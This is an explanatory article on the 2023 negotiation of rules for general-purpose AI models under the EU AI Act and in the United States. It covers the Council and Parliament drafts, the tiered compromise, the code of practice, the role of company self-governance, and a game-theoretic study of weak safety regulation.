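# Binding AI rules for large developers in the United States and the European Union in 2023, and the part played by company self-governance

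## Background: the developers, the lawmakers and the events of 2023

In 2023 the European Union and the United States both tried to write rules for the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. In December the EU reached a political agreement on the AI Act, which puts legal duties on the makers of such models. In the United States, President Joe Biden issued an executive order, and members of Congress put forward several proposals, but none became law that year. During the same year the largest developers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, made public pledges to the White House. Some of them also founded an industry body and published their own safety policies. Rules that companies set for themselves, alone or together, are called self-governance, and people still disagree about how much they shaped the binding law that followed.

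### General-purpose models and the companies that train them

Until the 2010s, a typical AI model did one job. Developers trained it on examples that people had labelled for that job, and a new job required new labels and a new model. Such models could also be fragile. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) mentions one that found brain tumours reliably in scans from one medical centre but did much worse on similar scans from another.

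To build a general-purpose AI model, a developer collects a very large body of text, images or other data and trains the model mostly to predict missing pieces of it. This method, called self-supervision, needs no human labels. A model that learns to predict well can also translate, summarise, write software or answer questions about tax, and other companies can build it into products its developer never planned.

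The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, adds a rough guide from the Act's preamble: at least a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The Commission's help pages for companies explain that a model needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become what the Act calls an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and its first version ran on the language model GPT-3.5. In 2023 many people, including members of the European Parliament, used "foundation model" to mean much the same as "general-purpose AI model". "Frontier model" meant, and still means, a general-purpose model at or near the highest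 level of capability of its time.

Few companies train frontier models, mainly because of the cost. The Act uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as an indicator that a model is among the most advanced, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros, and counts only "a handful of companies" with models in this class. Most of the money goes on specialised chips and the people who know how to use them. Far more companies build on these models than train them. A bank that adds a chatbot to its website usually rents access to another company's model and knows only what the developer discloses about the training.

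OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. EU legislators were by then well into work on the AI Act, which the Commission had designed to regulate AI according to its use. The draft banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring or border control, required some transparency about others and left the rest alone. A general-purpose model has no particular use (the same one can write a birthday poem and screen job applicants), so it is hard to fit into any of these categories, as Gstrein and colleagues observe.

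One reason for lawmakers to look at the model itself was that a flaw introduced during training passes into every product built on the model, and the companies that make those products may be unable to find or fix it. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, described Parliament's approach in 2023 as a "holistic value chain" perspective, which meant dealing with problems such as language bias early in development, whatever the final application. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from the research arm of the US Congress, also noted that larger models were showing abilities that their developers had not anticipated. A rule that applies only once somebody declares a use for a model will tend to miss such abilities.

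### How the EU makes a regulation

The AI Act is a regulation, which means it binds directly across the whole EU. The Belgian Foreign Ministry explains that a directive, the other main kind of EU law, sets a goal that each member state must write into its own law.

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose a regulation. Its draft goes to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and to the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. Each works out its own changes. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* notes that this first reading has no time limit, and that the Council often announces a "general approach" early on, a political statement of where the governments stand. The law passes only if both bodies adopt an identical text (Del Monte, 2025, *Understanding trilogue*, a Parliament briefing). They usually agree on that text in trilogues,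 closed meetings where representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate amendments. A trilogue deal has no legal force until the institutions formally approve it.

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the governments settled their general approach on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. Parliament had more time to react, and in May 2023 two of its committees backed what the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release called "tailor-made regimes" for general-purpose AI and foundation models. The full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the first trilogue met that evening, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Several governments attacked Parliament's approach in the autumn. General-purpose AI became one of the most disputed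 subjects, and negotiators reached agreement only in December 2023, after a session of some 36 hours. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The Act's entry into force did not yet oblige developers to do anything, because an EU regulation can apply in stages. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. During that first year, its officials held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, as the European Commission explained in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026). The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, changed the dates for high-risk systems before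 they arrived, and those rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models had almost twenty months between the political deal and the first day of their duties, and much of the practical detail took shape in that time.

### Four routes to a binding rule in the United States

Congress can pass a federal statute if majorities in the House and the Senate approve the same text and, normally, the president signs it. This route is the most durable but has produced the least. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts hundreds of bills since 2017 that mention artificial intelligence, of which fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. None gave any authority broad power to regulate AI. In August 2026, a selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals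 with intimate images published without consent.

An executive order is faster than legislation because the president can issue it without a vote. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has the force of law only where it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, and that a later president can generally revoke it. Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, for its reporting duty for developers, and President Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

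Federal agencies can also apply the laws they already enforce. On 25 April 2023, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a joint statement to that effect (EPIC, *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws*, 2023). "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," said the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, in the announcement the CFPB published. The CFPB had already told lenders in 2022 that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from explaining why they had refused someone credit. This route is quick because the laws already exist, but it is limited to the duties they contain. An agency can punish discrimination or deception by an AI company, but it cannot require the company to test a model for dangerous abilities before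 release if no statute does.

The fourth route is through the states. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 1,000 bills mentioning AI that legislators in at least 48 states introduced in the 2025 season. Most were minor, but some states have passed far-reaching rules. For example, California enacted a law in 2024 that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Congress can override such laws through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law on the same matter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a 2026 draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would for three years preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

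### Voluntary commitments, co-regulation and binding rules

A binding rule is one that a public authority or a court can enforce against a company. One example is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the law behind the CFPB's warning to lenders. A lender that rejects an applicant must be ready to give the reasons, and a lender that breaks this rule can be taken to court.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty of its own for breaking it. In 1998, for example, the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, but nobody could fine a carmaker for missing that target.

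Under co-regulation, lawmakers set a duty and industry helps draft the text that sets out how to meet it. For example, EU law requires toys to be safe, and European standards bodies, with manufacturers on their committees, write the detailed tests for hazards such as small parts that a child could swallow. Authorities presume that a toy built to the standard meets the law.

The AI Act has a similar arrangement for general-purpose models, called the code of practice. A developer that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance but gains no presumption of conformity, so the code has a weaker legal effect than a standard for toys. Nearly 1,000 interested parties took part in the drafting, under independent chairs. *Dawn of the EU's AI Act*, the law firm White & Case's account of the political deal, reported in December 2023 that industry would help to write these codes.

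### The year 2023 in dates

| Date | Event | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | A US Senate subcommittee questions OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two other witnesses on rules for AI | Hearing |
| 14 June | The European Parliament adopts its version of the AI Act, with duties for foundation models | Negotiating position |
| 21 July | Seven companies give the White House pledges on safety, security and trust | Voluntary commitment |
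| 26 July | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum | Industry body |
| 8 September | Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley publish a framework for licensing advanced AI | Outline of a statute |
| 19 September | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Company safety policy |
| 30 October | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Executive order, revoked in January 2025 |
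| November | France, Germany and Italy propose codes of conduct for foundation models in a joint paper | Negotiating paper |
| 8–9 December | Parliament and Council negotiators agree on the AI Act | Provisional agreement, later law |
| 18 December | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Company safety policy |

The American entries involve a small circle of people. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee that met on 16 May (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman discussed an agency that would license AI programs, and several senators of both parties liked the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The subcommittee met again on 25 July, four days after the White House pledges, and Blumenthal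 opened by commending the administration for recognising the need to act (Crowell & Moring, *The Future is Here*, 2023). It met once more on 12 September, four days after he and Hawley had published their framework. The witnesses included Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023), whose company had signed up to the July pledges. *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), an October survey by the law firm Covington, described officials who were still educating themselves about the technology while they drafted rules for it.

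### Three ways a pledge can bear on a law

Companies may make pledges because they expect a law. A developer that expects a testing requirement, for example, may promise tests early to prepare for it or to look responsible when it arrives. If this happened in 2023, the pledges should come after the lawmakers' actions and address roughly the same topics.

A pledge can also forestall a law if it persuades legislators that a statute can wait or require less. The Congressional Research Service reports that opponents of broad federal rules point to the steps industry is already taking to regulate itself. It is harder to establish whether this argument changed any legislator's mind, because a bill can fail for many other reasons.

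A pledge can also supply the law's text. Officials who must define a proper safety test may find that only the companies have written one down, and borrow it. The law and the pledge would then share wording and procedures. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act's reliance on standards and codes leaves companies discretion that could weaken its constraints on AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight.

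A company's voluntary promise can be a response to an expected law, a reason to delay one, and a basis for a later one. A company might promise to test its models because it expects a law, and a hesitant senator might see the promise as a reason to wait. Two years later, an official in Brussels might use the company's test procedure as the starting point for a binding duty.

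## How general-purpose models came under the EU AI Act

In the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, almost all the duties fell on the "provider" of an AI system, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data quality and human oversight, but the company that had trained the model inside the software would not. The Commission mentioned suppliers of "pre-trained models" only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains an EU law without creating duties. It wrote that they "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that used their products and with the authorities.

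*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written shortly after the final negotiations, links this light treatment to the narrow, single-task models the Commission had in mind. The Commission assumed that a company building a high-risk product would get the information it needed from its supplier. The Council and Parliament replaced that assumption over the next two and a half years.

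### The Council's three drafts

The Council's presidency, which passes to a different national government every six months, drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia wrote the first one in November 2021. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces Slovenia's reasoning that a general-purpose system has no "intended purpose" in the Act's sense, so the Act should not cover it until somebody gives it one. Under a new Article 52a, a bank that built a credit-scoring tool on another company's language model would have become the provider and taken on every duty, including duties about training data it had never seen, while the model's developer would have had no duties.

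France took over in January 2022 and reversed this. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, would have required any general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose to meet five of the high-risk requirements itself. They covered risk management, training data, technical documentation, instructions for users, and accuracy and cybersecurity. The developer would have had to check its own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years and give information to companies that built high-risk products on the system.

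A model that can write a letter can usually also assess a job application, so the words "may be used" covered almost every general-purpose model. But a developer could avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt altogether.

In the second half of 2022, the Czech presidency kept the French structure, but under the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) the high-risk requirements no longer applied directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first consult, study the likely impact and adopt an implementing act, a set of detailed rules under the main law, to specify how the requirements applied. This procedure left national governments "the final say". It also let them agree on a text while they still disagreed about its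 content, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out. A developer who read the Council's position in December 2022 could not have known what the law would require. BusinessEurope, which speaks for European employers, still said it was "gravely troubled" by the Act's overall direction.

### Parliament's duties for every foundation model

Members of the European Parliament focused on foundation models themselves rather than on their possible high-risk uses. Their reason was the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems", as quoted in *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’*, a report on the committee text by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

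The position that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 contained a new Article 28b. Before releasing a foundation model, every developer would have had to:

- identify and reduce the risks it could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment or to democratic government, and document those it could not remove;
- use only datasets that it had checked for suitability and bias;
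- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them with independent experts;
- cut energy use and waste, once standards for this existed, and make the model's consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and instructions for the companies that build on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years;
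- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Developers could not avoid Article 28b by forbidding certain uses of their models. The article also covered free and open-source models, and a start-up with a modest model had the same duties as OpenAI. But the duties depended heavily on words such as "appropriate", which Parliament left to be defined by later standards and guidance on benchmarks.

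### How the models of 2023 scored

The day after the vote, researchers at Stanford University published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which assessed existing models against Parliament's draft. The researchers counted 22 requirements for foundation models and chose the 12 that outsiders could judge from public information. These covered training data (three requirements), computing resources (two), the model itself (four) and its deployment (three). The team wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement, so the highest possible total was 48. Two researchers then independently scored the flagship models of ten developers. Their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), and the whole team settled the remaining differences.

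BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, scored highest, with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21 (Tech Brew, 2023). Anthropic, AI21 Labs and the German company Aleph Alpha each got less than a quarter of the possible points.

The results depended heavily on how a developer released its model. EleutherAI, which releases its models openly, scored 19 of 20 points for data and computing resources. Google scored 11 of 12 for deployment, which a company can monitor more easily when the model stays on its own servers. Most developers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. The draft required developers to explain which risks they had left unmitigated and why, but none of the ten did.

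The scores measured disclosure more than safety. A developer that tested its model thoroughly but published nothing could have received a zero. Bommasani and colleagues also warned that they had left out some of the most demanding requirements, so the scores understated the work ahead. They still thought compliance was feasible, partly because taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gave a total of 42. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI did well where it kept control of its model and Hugging Face did well where it gave control away, and no developer can easily do both.

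### The tiered compromise and the walkout

Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023 and had to reconcile two texts aimed at different points in the supply chain. It proposed dividing foundation models into tiers, with some duties for all of them and stricter ones for "high-impact" models. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a report by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the Spanish proposal of 7 November. Under this proposal, the Commission alone would enforce certain duties and could demand access to a model to investigate it. High-impact models would also undergo adversarial evaluation, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Negotiators had already accepted the tiered approach at an earlier trilogue, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*.

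Then France, Germany and Italy asked the Spanish presidency to change its approach. Brussels Signal (2023) reported that Parliament's officials walked out of the talks in protest. The three governments' position was a little surprising, because tiers would have put the heaviest duties on large American companies. But according to The Decoder, they feared that customers would trust smaller European developers less if the strict rules covered only their American rivals. A commentator on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed the change to pressure from Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart, Mistral.

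On 15 November Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, acknowledged that the talks might progress again if the Act left foundation models to later implementing acts, as the Council had proposed in 2022. "But delegating is not the desired scenario," he said, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

### "Mandatory self-regulation"

Three days later, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They started from the principle that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, but objected to "un-tested norms" for the foundation models they are built on. For those models, the governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow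 principles the G7 was developing in its Hiroshima process. They also rejected a two-tier approach, so the same arrangement would cover every developer.

The compulsory part was a model card, which describes what a model can do and where it fails. Each developer would have to write one for every foundation model and make it available. The governments' examples of what to include came from what companies already published, such as the number of parameters, intended uses, known limitations, and the results of bias studies and security tests.

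An AI governance body could help to write guidelines and check how developers used the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and failed to correct the problem, the EU could set up a system of sanctions after an impact assessment.

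Although the paper used the word "mandatory", no authority could at first have fined a developer for failing to publish a card, and introducing fines would have required a further decision. The governments also set no minimum standard for a model, so a developer could have complied by accurately describing a dangerous one. Their proposal was the clearest attempt in the EU that year to replace enforceable duties with company practice, since the cards were to follow "best practices within the developers community".

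Reuters, in a report that Euronews carried as *EU AI Act* (2023), expected the paper to speed up the talks, while Agence Europe thought a tiered compromise was now less likely.

### The deal of 8–9 December

On 28 November the Spanish presidency sent the other governments a new text, printed in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The text kept the tiers and the legal duties on models. But the presidency described the duties as "very limited", let developers meet them through codes of practice, and added a footnote suggesting a recital on model cards.

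Negotiators settled on roughly this structure, with some changes, in the long session that ended on 9 December. Spain's text would have required every developer to evaluate its model, but the deal required this only in the upper tier. The deal also brought more models into that tier by lowering the computing threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. The Commission would update the threshold through delegated acts, which give national governments less control than the implementing acts Spain had wanted.

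| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models, on equal terms | All foundation models, on equal terms | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk |
| Duty to assess and reduce risks | Every developer | None in law | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| Disclosure | Documentation for companies downstream, public summary of copyrighted training data | Model card | Documentation for authorities and companies downstream, public summary of training content |
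| Source of the detail | Standards and guidance | Codes of conduct | Codes of practice, later standards |
| Highest fine | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million | None at first | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

Parliament won its main point, that the law itself would impose duties on model developers and back them with fines. The fines were higher than Parliament had proposed. However, most of the substance of Article 28b survived only for the upper tier, and developers of open-source models outside that tier gained a partial exemption. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) counts 25 requirements for general-purpose models in the final Act, most of them duties to give information to authorities or downstream companies. Only one requires public disclosure, which Parliament's draft had emphasised.

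France, Germany and Italy lost on tiers and sanctions. Codes became the normal way to comply, which resembles what they had asked for, but it is hard to credit their paper with the idea because the draft Act already had an article on codes of conduct, which the three governments cited. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* finds other precedents for the deal in recent EU law, including the Digital Services Act, which places basic duties on all online platforms and additional ones on very large platforms.

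The lower tier disappointed some supporters of regulation. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called its minimum standards "extremely toothless" in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023). He believed that only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models exceeded the upper threshold. GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard would then face few requirements beyond transparency and respect for copyright. By August 2024, the number of models above the threshold had grown to eight, including Mistral Large, according to the estimates that Bommasani and colleagues used.

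### Should the law regulate applications or models?

The argument for regulating applications is that harm depends on how a model is used. A language model's wrong answer matters far more in a prescription than in a recipe. The company that makes the prescription software knows its users and can test for their needs, while the model's developer cannot foresee every use. Rules on the model would also impose costs on products that pose hardly any risk. According to DailyAI, the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that if Europe wanted a place among the world's best in AI, "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology."

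The governments' complaint about "un-tested norms" also had some basis. The Stanford researchers supported Parliament's transparency duties, but they described standards for evaluating foundation models as a work in progress. A legal duty to reach "appropriate" safety is hard to meet or enforce without an agreed way to measure safety.

Hacker replied with a common principle from the economics of law, that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If a model has a security flaw, its developer can repair it once. Otherwise every company that builds on the model must deal with the flaw separately, which Hacker described as fixing the same error "a thousand times". He also cited an estimate by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that compliance would cost about 1% of total development costs for models in the class of GPT-3.5, though a low cost does not prove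 that the required tests work. His argument is strong for flaws that a developer can find and repair centrally, but weaker for errors that show up only in one hospital's records or one country's tax rules.

Some dangers also arise outside regulated applications. Hacker mentioned malicious software and biological or chemical terrorism. Rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring or credit-scoring software, would not apply to a criminal who asks a chatbot for help writing a computer virus. The three governments could answer that they supported rules for general-purpose systems, which would include the chatbot. Those rules would still not cover a developer that publishes a model for others to download and offers no product of its own.

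The objection that duties on models broke with the Act's risk-based logic is less convincing. As *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues, the deal added a category of risk for harms that do not belong to any single use, and only a few developers would have extra duties, while many companies downstream would benefit. The article is much less confident about measurement. It criticises the available benchmarks and expects a threshold based on computing power to lose its usefulness as smaller models improve.

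The Stanford scores also supported Parliament's case. The Commission had assumed in 2021 that downstream companies could get the information they needed, but in June 2023 most large developers published little about their data or testing. Some customers may have learned more through contracts that the Stanford team could not see. But a small company with a legal duty to check its product had no obvious way to make OpenAI or Google answer its questions.

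### When weak rules lower safety

Two years after the dispute, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) used game theory to study where in the supply chain safety rules should apply. In its model, a developer first builds a general-purpose AI model with performance α₀ and safety β₀. A specialist, such as a maker of hospital software, raises these to α₁ and β₁ and sells the product. The two companies share the revenue, and each pays for its own improvements, at a cost that rises with the square of the improvement. Before either company invests, a regulator may set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.

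In the simplest example, each unit of performance or safety earns one unit of revenue, and the companies split it equally. Their profits are then:

Developer: ½(α₁ + β₁) − α₀² − β₀²

Specialist: ½(α₁ + β₁) − (α₁ − α₀)² − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each stops at 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product to 0.4, which is below the unregulated level, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can then stop investing in safety, because the specialist must reach 0.4 to sell anything. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so it gains overall, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

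Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. In the example, it happens for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5. A minimum of 0.6 would increase safety, although the specialist would pay for all of it. The researchers prove that if costs are quadratic and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation, some weak rule for the specialist backfires. In their simulations, backfiring still occurred when the companies could bargain over the revenue. Rules for the developer alone did not backfire.

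Rules for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.375 to about 0.44. Each company wants the other to invest more, and an enforceable minimum makes a promise to do so credible. Without one, neither could rely on such a promise, because the specialist moves last and gains by investing less than it agreed.

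The proofs treat safety as a single number and assume that customers pay for it and that the regulator detects and punishes every violation. They cover one developer and one specialist, with no competitors. The specialist can add safety but never remove it, although Laufer and colleagues note that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards in practice. If customers paid nothing for safety, the companies would provide none without regulation, so a weak rule could not make matters worse.

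The Commission's 2021 draft and the three-government paper both put the enforceable requirements on systems and left developers of the underlying models facing little or no enforcement. Regulation can backfire under that arrangement. Whether it would have done so depends on how the Act's high-risk requirements compare with the safety that companies would have provided anyway, which can't be determined from the theoretical model. That model also treats regulation as a minimum level of safety, whereas most of the final Act's duties for AI model developers are to disclose information.

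## What the EU Act requires of model developers, and how it is enforced

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

### Duties for every provider

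The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page of its online edition of the Act, lists four duties. Every provider must:

- write technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, keep this up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
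- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

A provider must give its technical documentation to an authority only on request, and the authority must keep it confidential. Companies that build on a provider's model are guaranteed more information than they were in 2023. Providers can still protect their trade secrets, but an annex to the Act sets out the minimum they must disclose to these companies.

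The copyright duty builds on a 2019 directive that lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rights holder objects. A newspaper, for example, can object by putting a machine-readable notice on its website. Providers must find and respect such objections, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary.

None of these duties sets a standard for how the model behaves. In this respect, the basic tier is fairly close to the model cards that France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023.

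Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the parameters along with information on the model's architecture and use. These providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because the published parameters do not reveal which books or websites the developer copied. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

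### Further duties for models with systemic risk

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives four more duties for this upper tier. It also reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the models.

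A provider of such a model must evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

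These duties do concern the model's safety, but the Act does not specify how much testing is enough or what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity. Parliament's 2023 draft had the same weakness. The code of practice is meant to supply these details.

### How the code of practice works

Article 56, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, makes the AI Office responsible for getting a code of practice written. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to help draft it, and civil society groups, academics and downstream companies may support the work. The code was due by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, so companies could not count on avoiding detailed rules by refusing to cooperate.

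The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), a group of nine, led the work on the safety chapter and revised the text over nine months in response to comments from providers, civil society and other experts. The Commission published the code on 10 July, about two months late and three weeks before the duties took effect, as Andrews reported for the IAPP.

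The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then had to assess whether the code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the Board confirmed that it was adequate. This is weaker than formal approval, which the Commission may grant through an implementing act that gives a code "general validity" throughout the EU.

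To sign the code, a senior executive fills in a form and emails it to the AI Office. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether they follow it, which makes supervision more predictable. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A provider whose models carry no systemic risk can sign only the Article 53 commitments.

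A company that does not sign the code of practice has the same duties as one that does, and faces no penalty for not signing. But it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. For example, it would have to explain how it evaluates a model and why that method satisfies Article 55, while a signatory can refer to a procedure the Commission has already judged adequate.

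Providers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The AI Office must first find the standard suitable, according to a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. A provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which the code does not give. Replacing the code with a standard would also move the drafting from experts chosen by the Commission to the standards bodies.

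### How the code differs from the codes of conduct proposed in 2023

The names are similar, and both arrangements leave much of the detail to a document outside the law, but the two documents have very different legal status.

| | Codes of conduct in the three-government paper | Code of practice under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum duty | A model card for every foundation model | Articles 53 and 55, whether or not the company signs |
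| Tiers | None | Additional duties for models with systemic risk |
| Author of the detail | Developers' best practices, possibly with guidelines from a governance body | Independent experts, with comments from industry and others |
| Way to comply | Follow the code | Follow the code or a harmonised standard, or show other adequate means |
| Supervisor | A body that could check how developers used the cards | AI Office, with power to demand documents and access to the model |
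| Response to a first breach | Publication of the suspected violation | Orders, and a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Further sanctions | Possible after repeated breaches and an impact assessment | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |

The Act adds a legal duty, a supervisor with investigative powers and a fine. A company that withdraws from the code still has to comply with the Act, whereas the 2023 proposal would have left very little in place without the code.

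### What the code contains

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form where providers can record the information Article 53 requires. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise to draw up a copyright policy, keep it up to date and put it into practice. These measures do not affect copyright law itself, according to the copy of the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so a provider could follow the chapter and still lose a case against an author.

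The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it together with a statement by the chairs, who expected it to cover between 5 and 15 companies. A signatory first writes a "Safety and Security Framework", a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. Before it releases a model, it must then:

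1. identify the systemic risks, including some that the code specifies for every signatory;
2. write scenarios for each risk, test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be;
3. compare the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests or safeguards that fail;
4. add safeguards and repeat the assessment if the risk is too high.

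The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back the model, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary.

This procedure closely resembles the safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, which tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Under the code, a signatory must similarly define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do, include at least one tier that its model has not reached, and describe in advance the safeguards that each tier would require.

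The overlap is large enough for one document to serve both purposes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, is based mainly on the code's safety chapter and secondarily on elements common to company policies. The code's drafters probably borrowed from the companies' frameworks, which came first. The resemblance alone cannot prove this, because company staff and outside experts were discussing the same ideas in those years.

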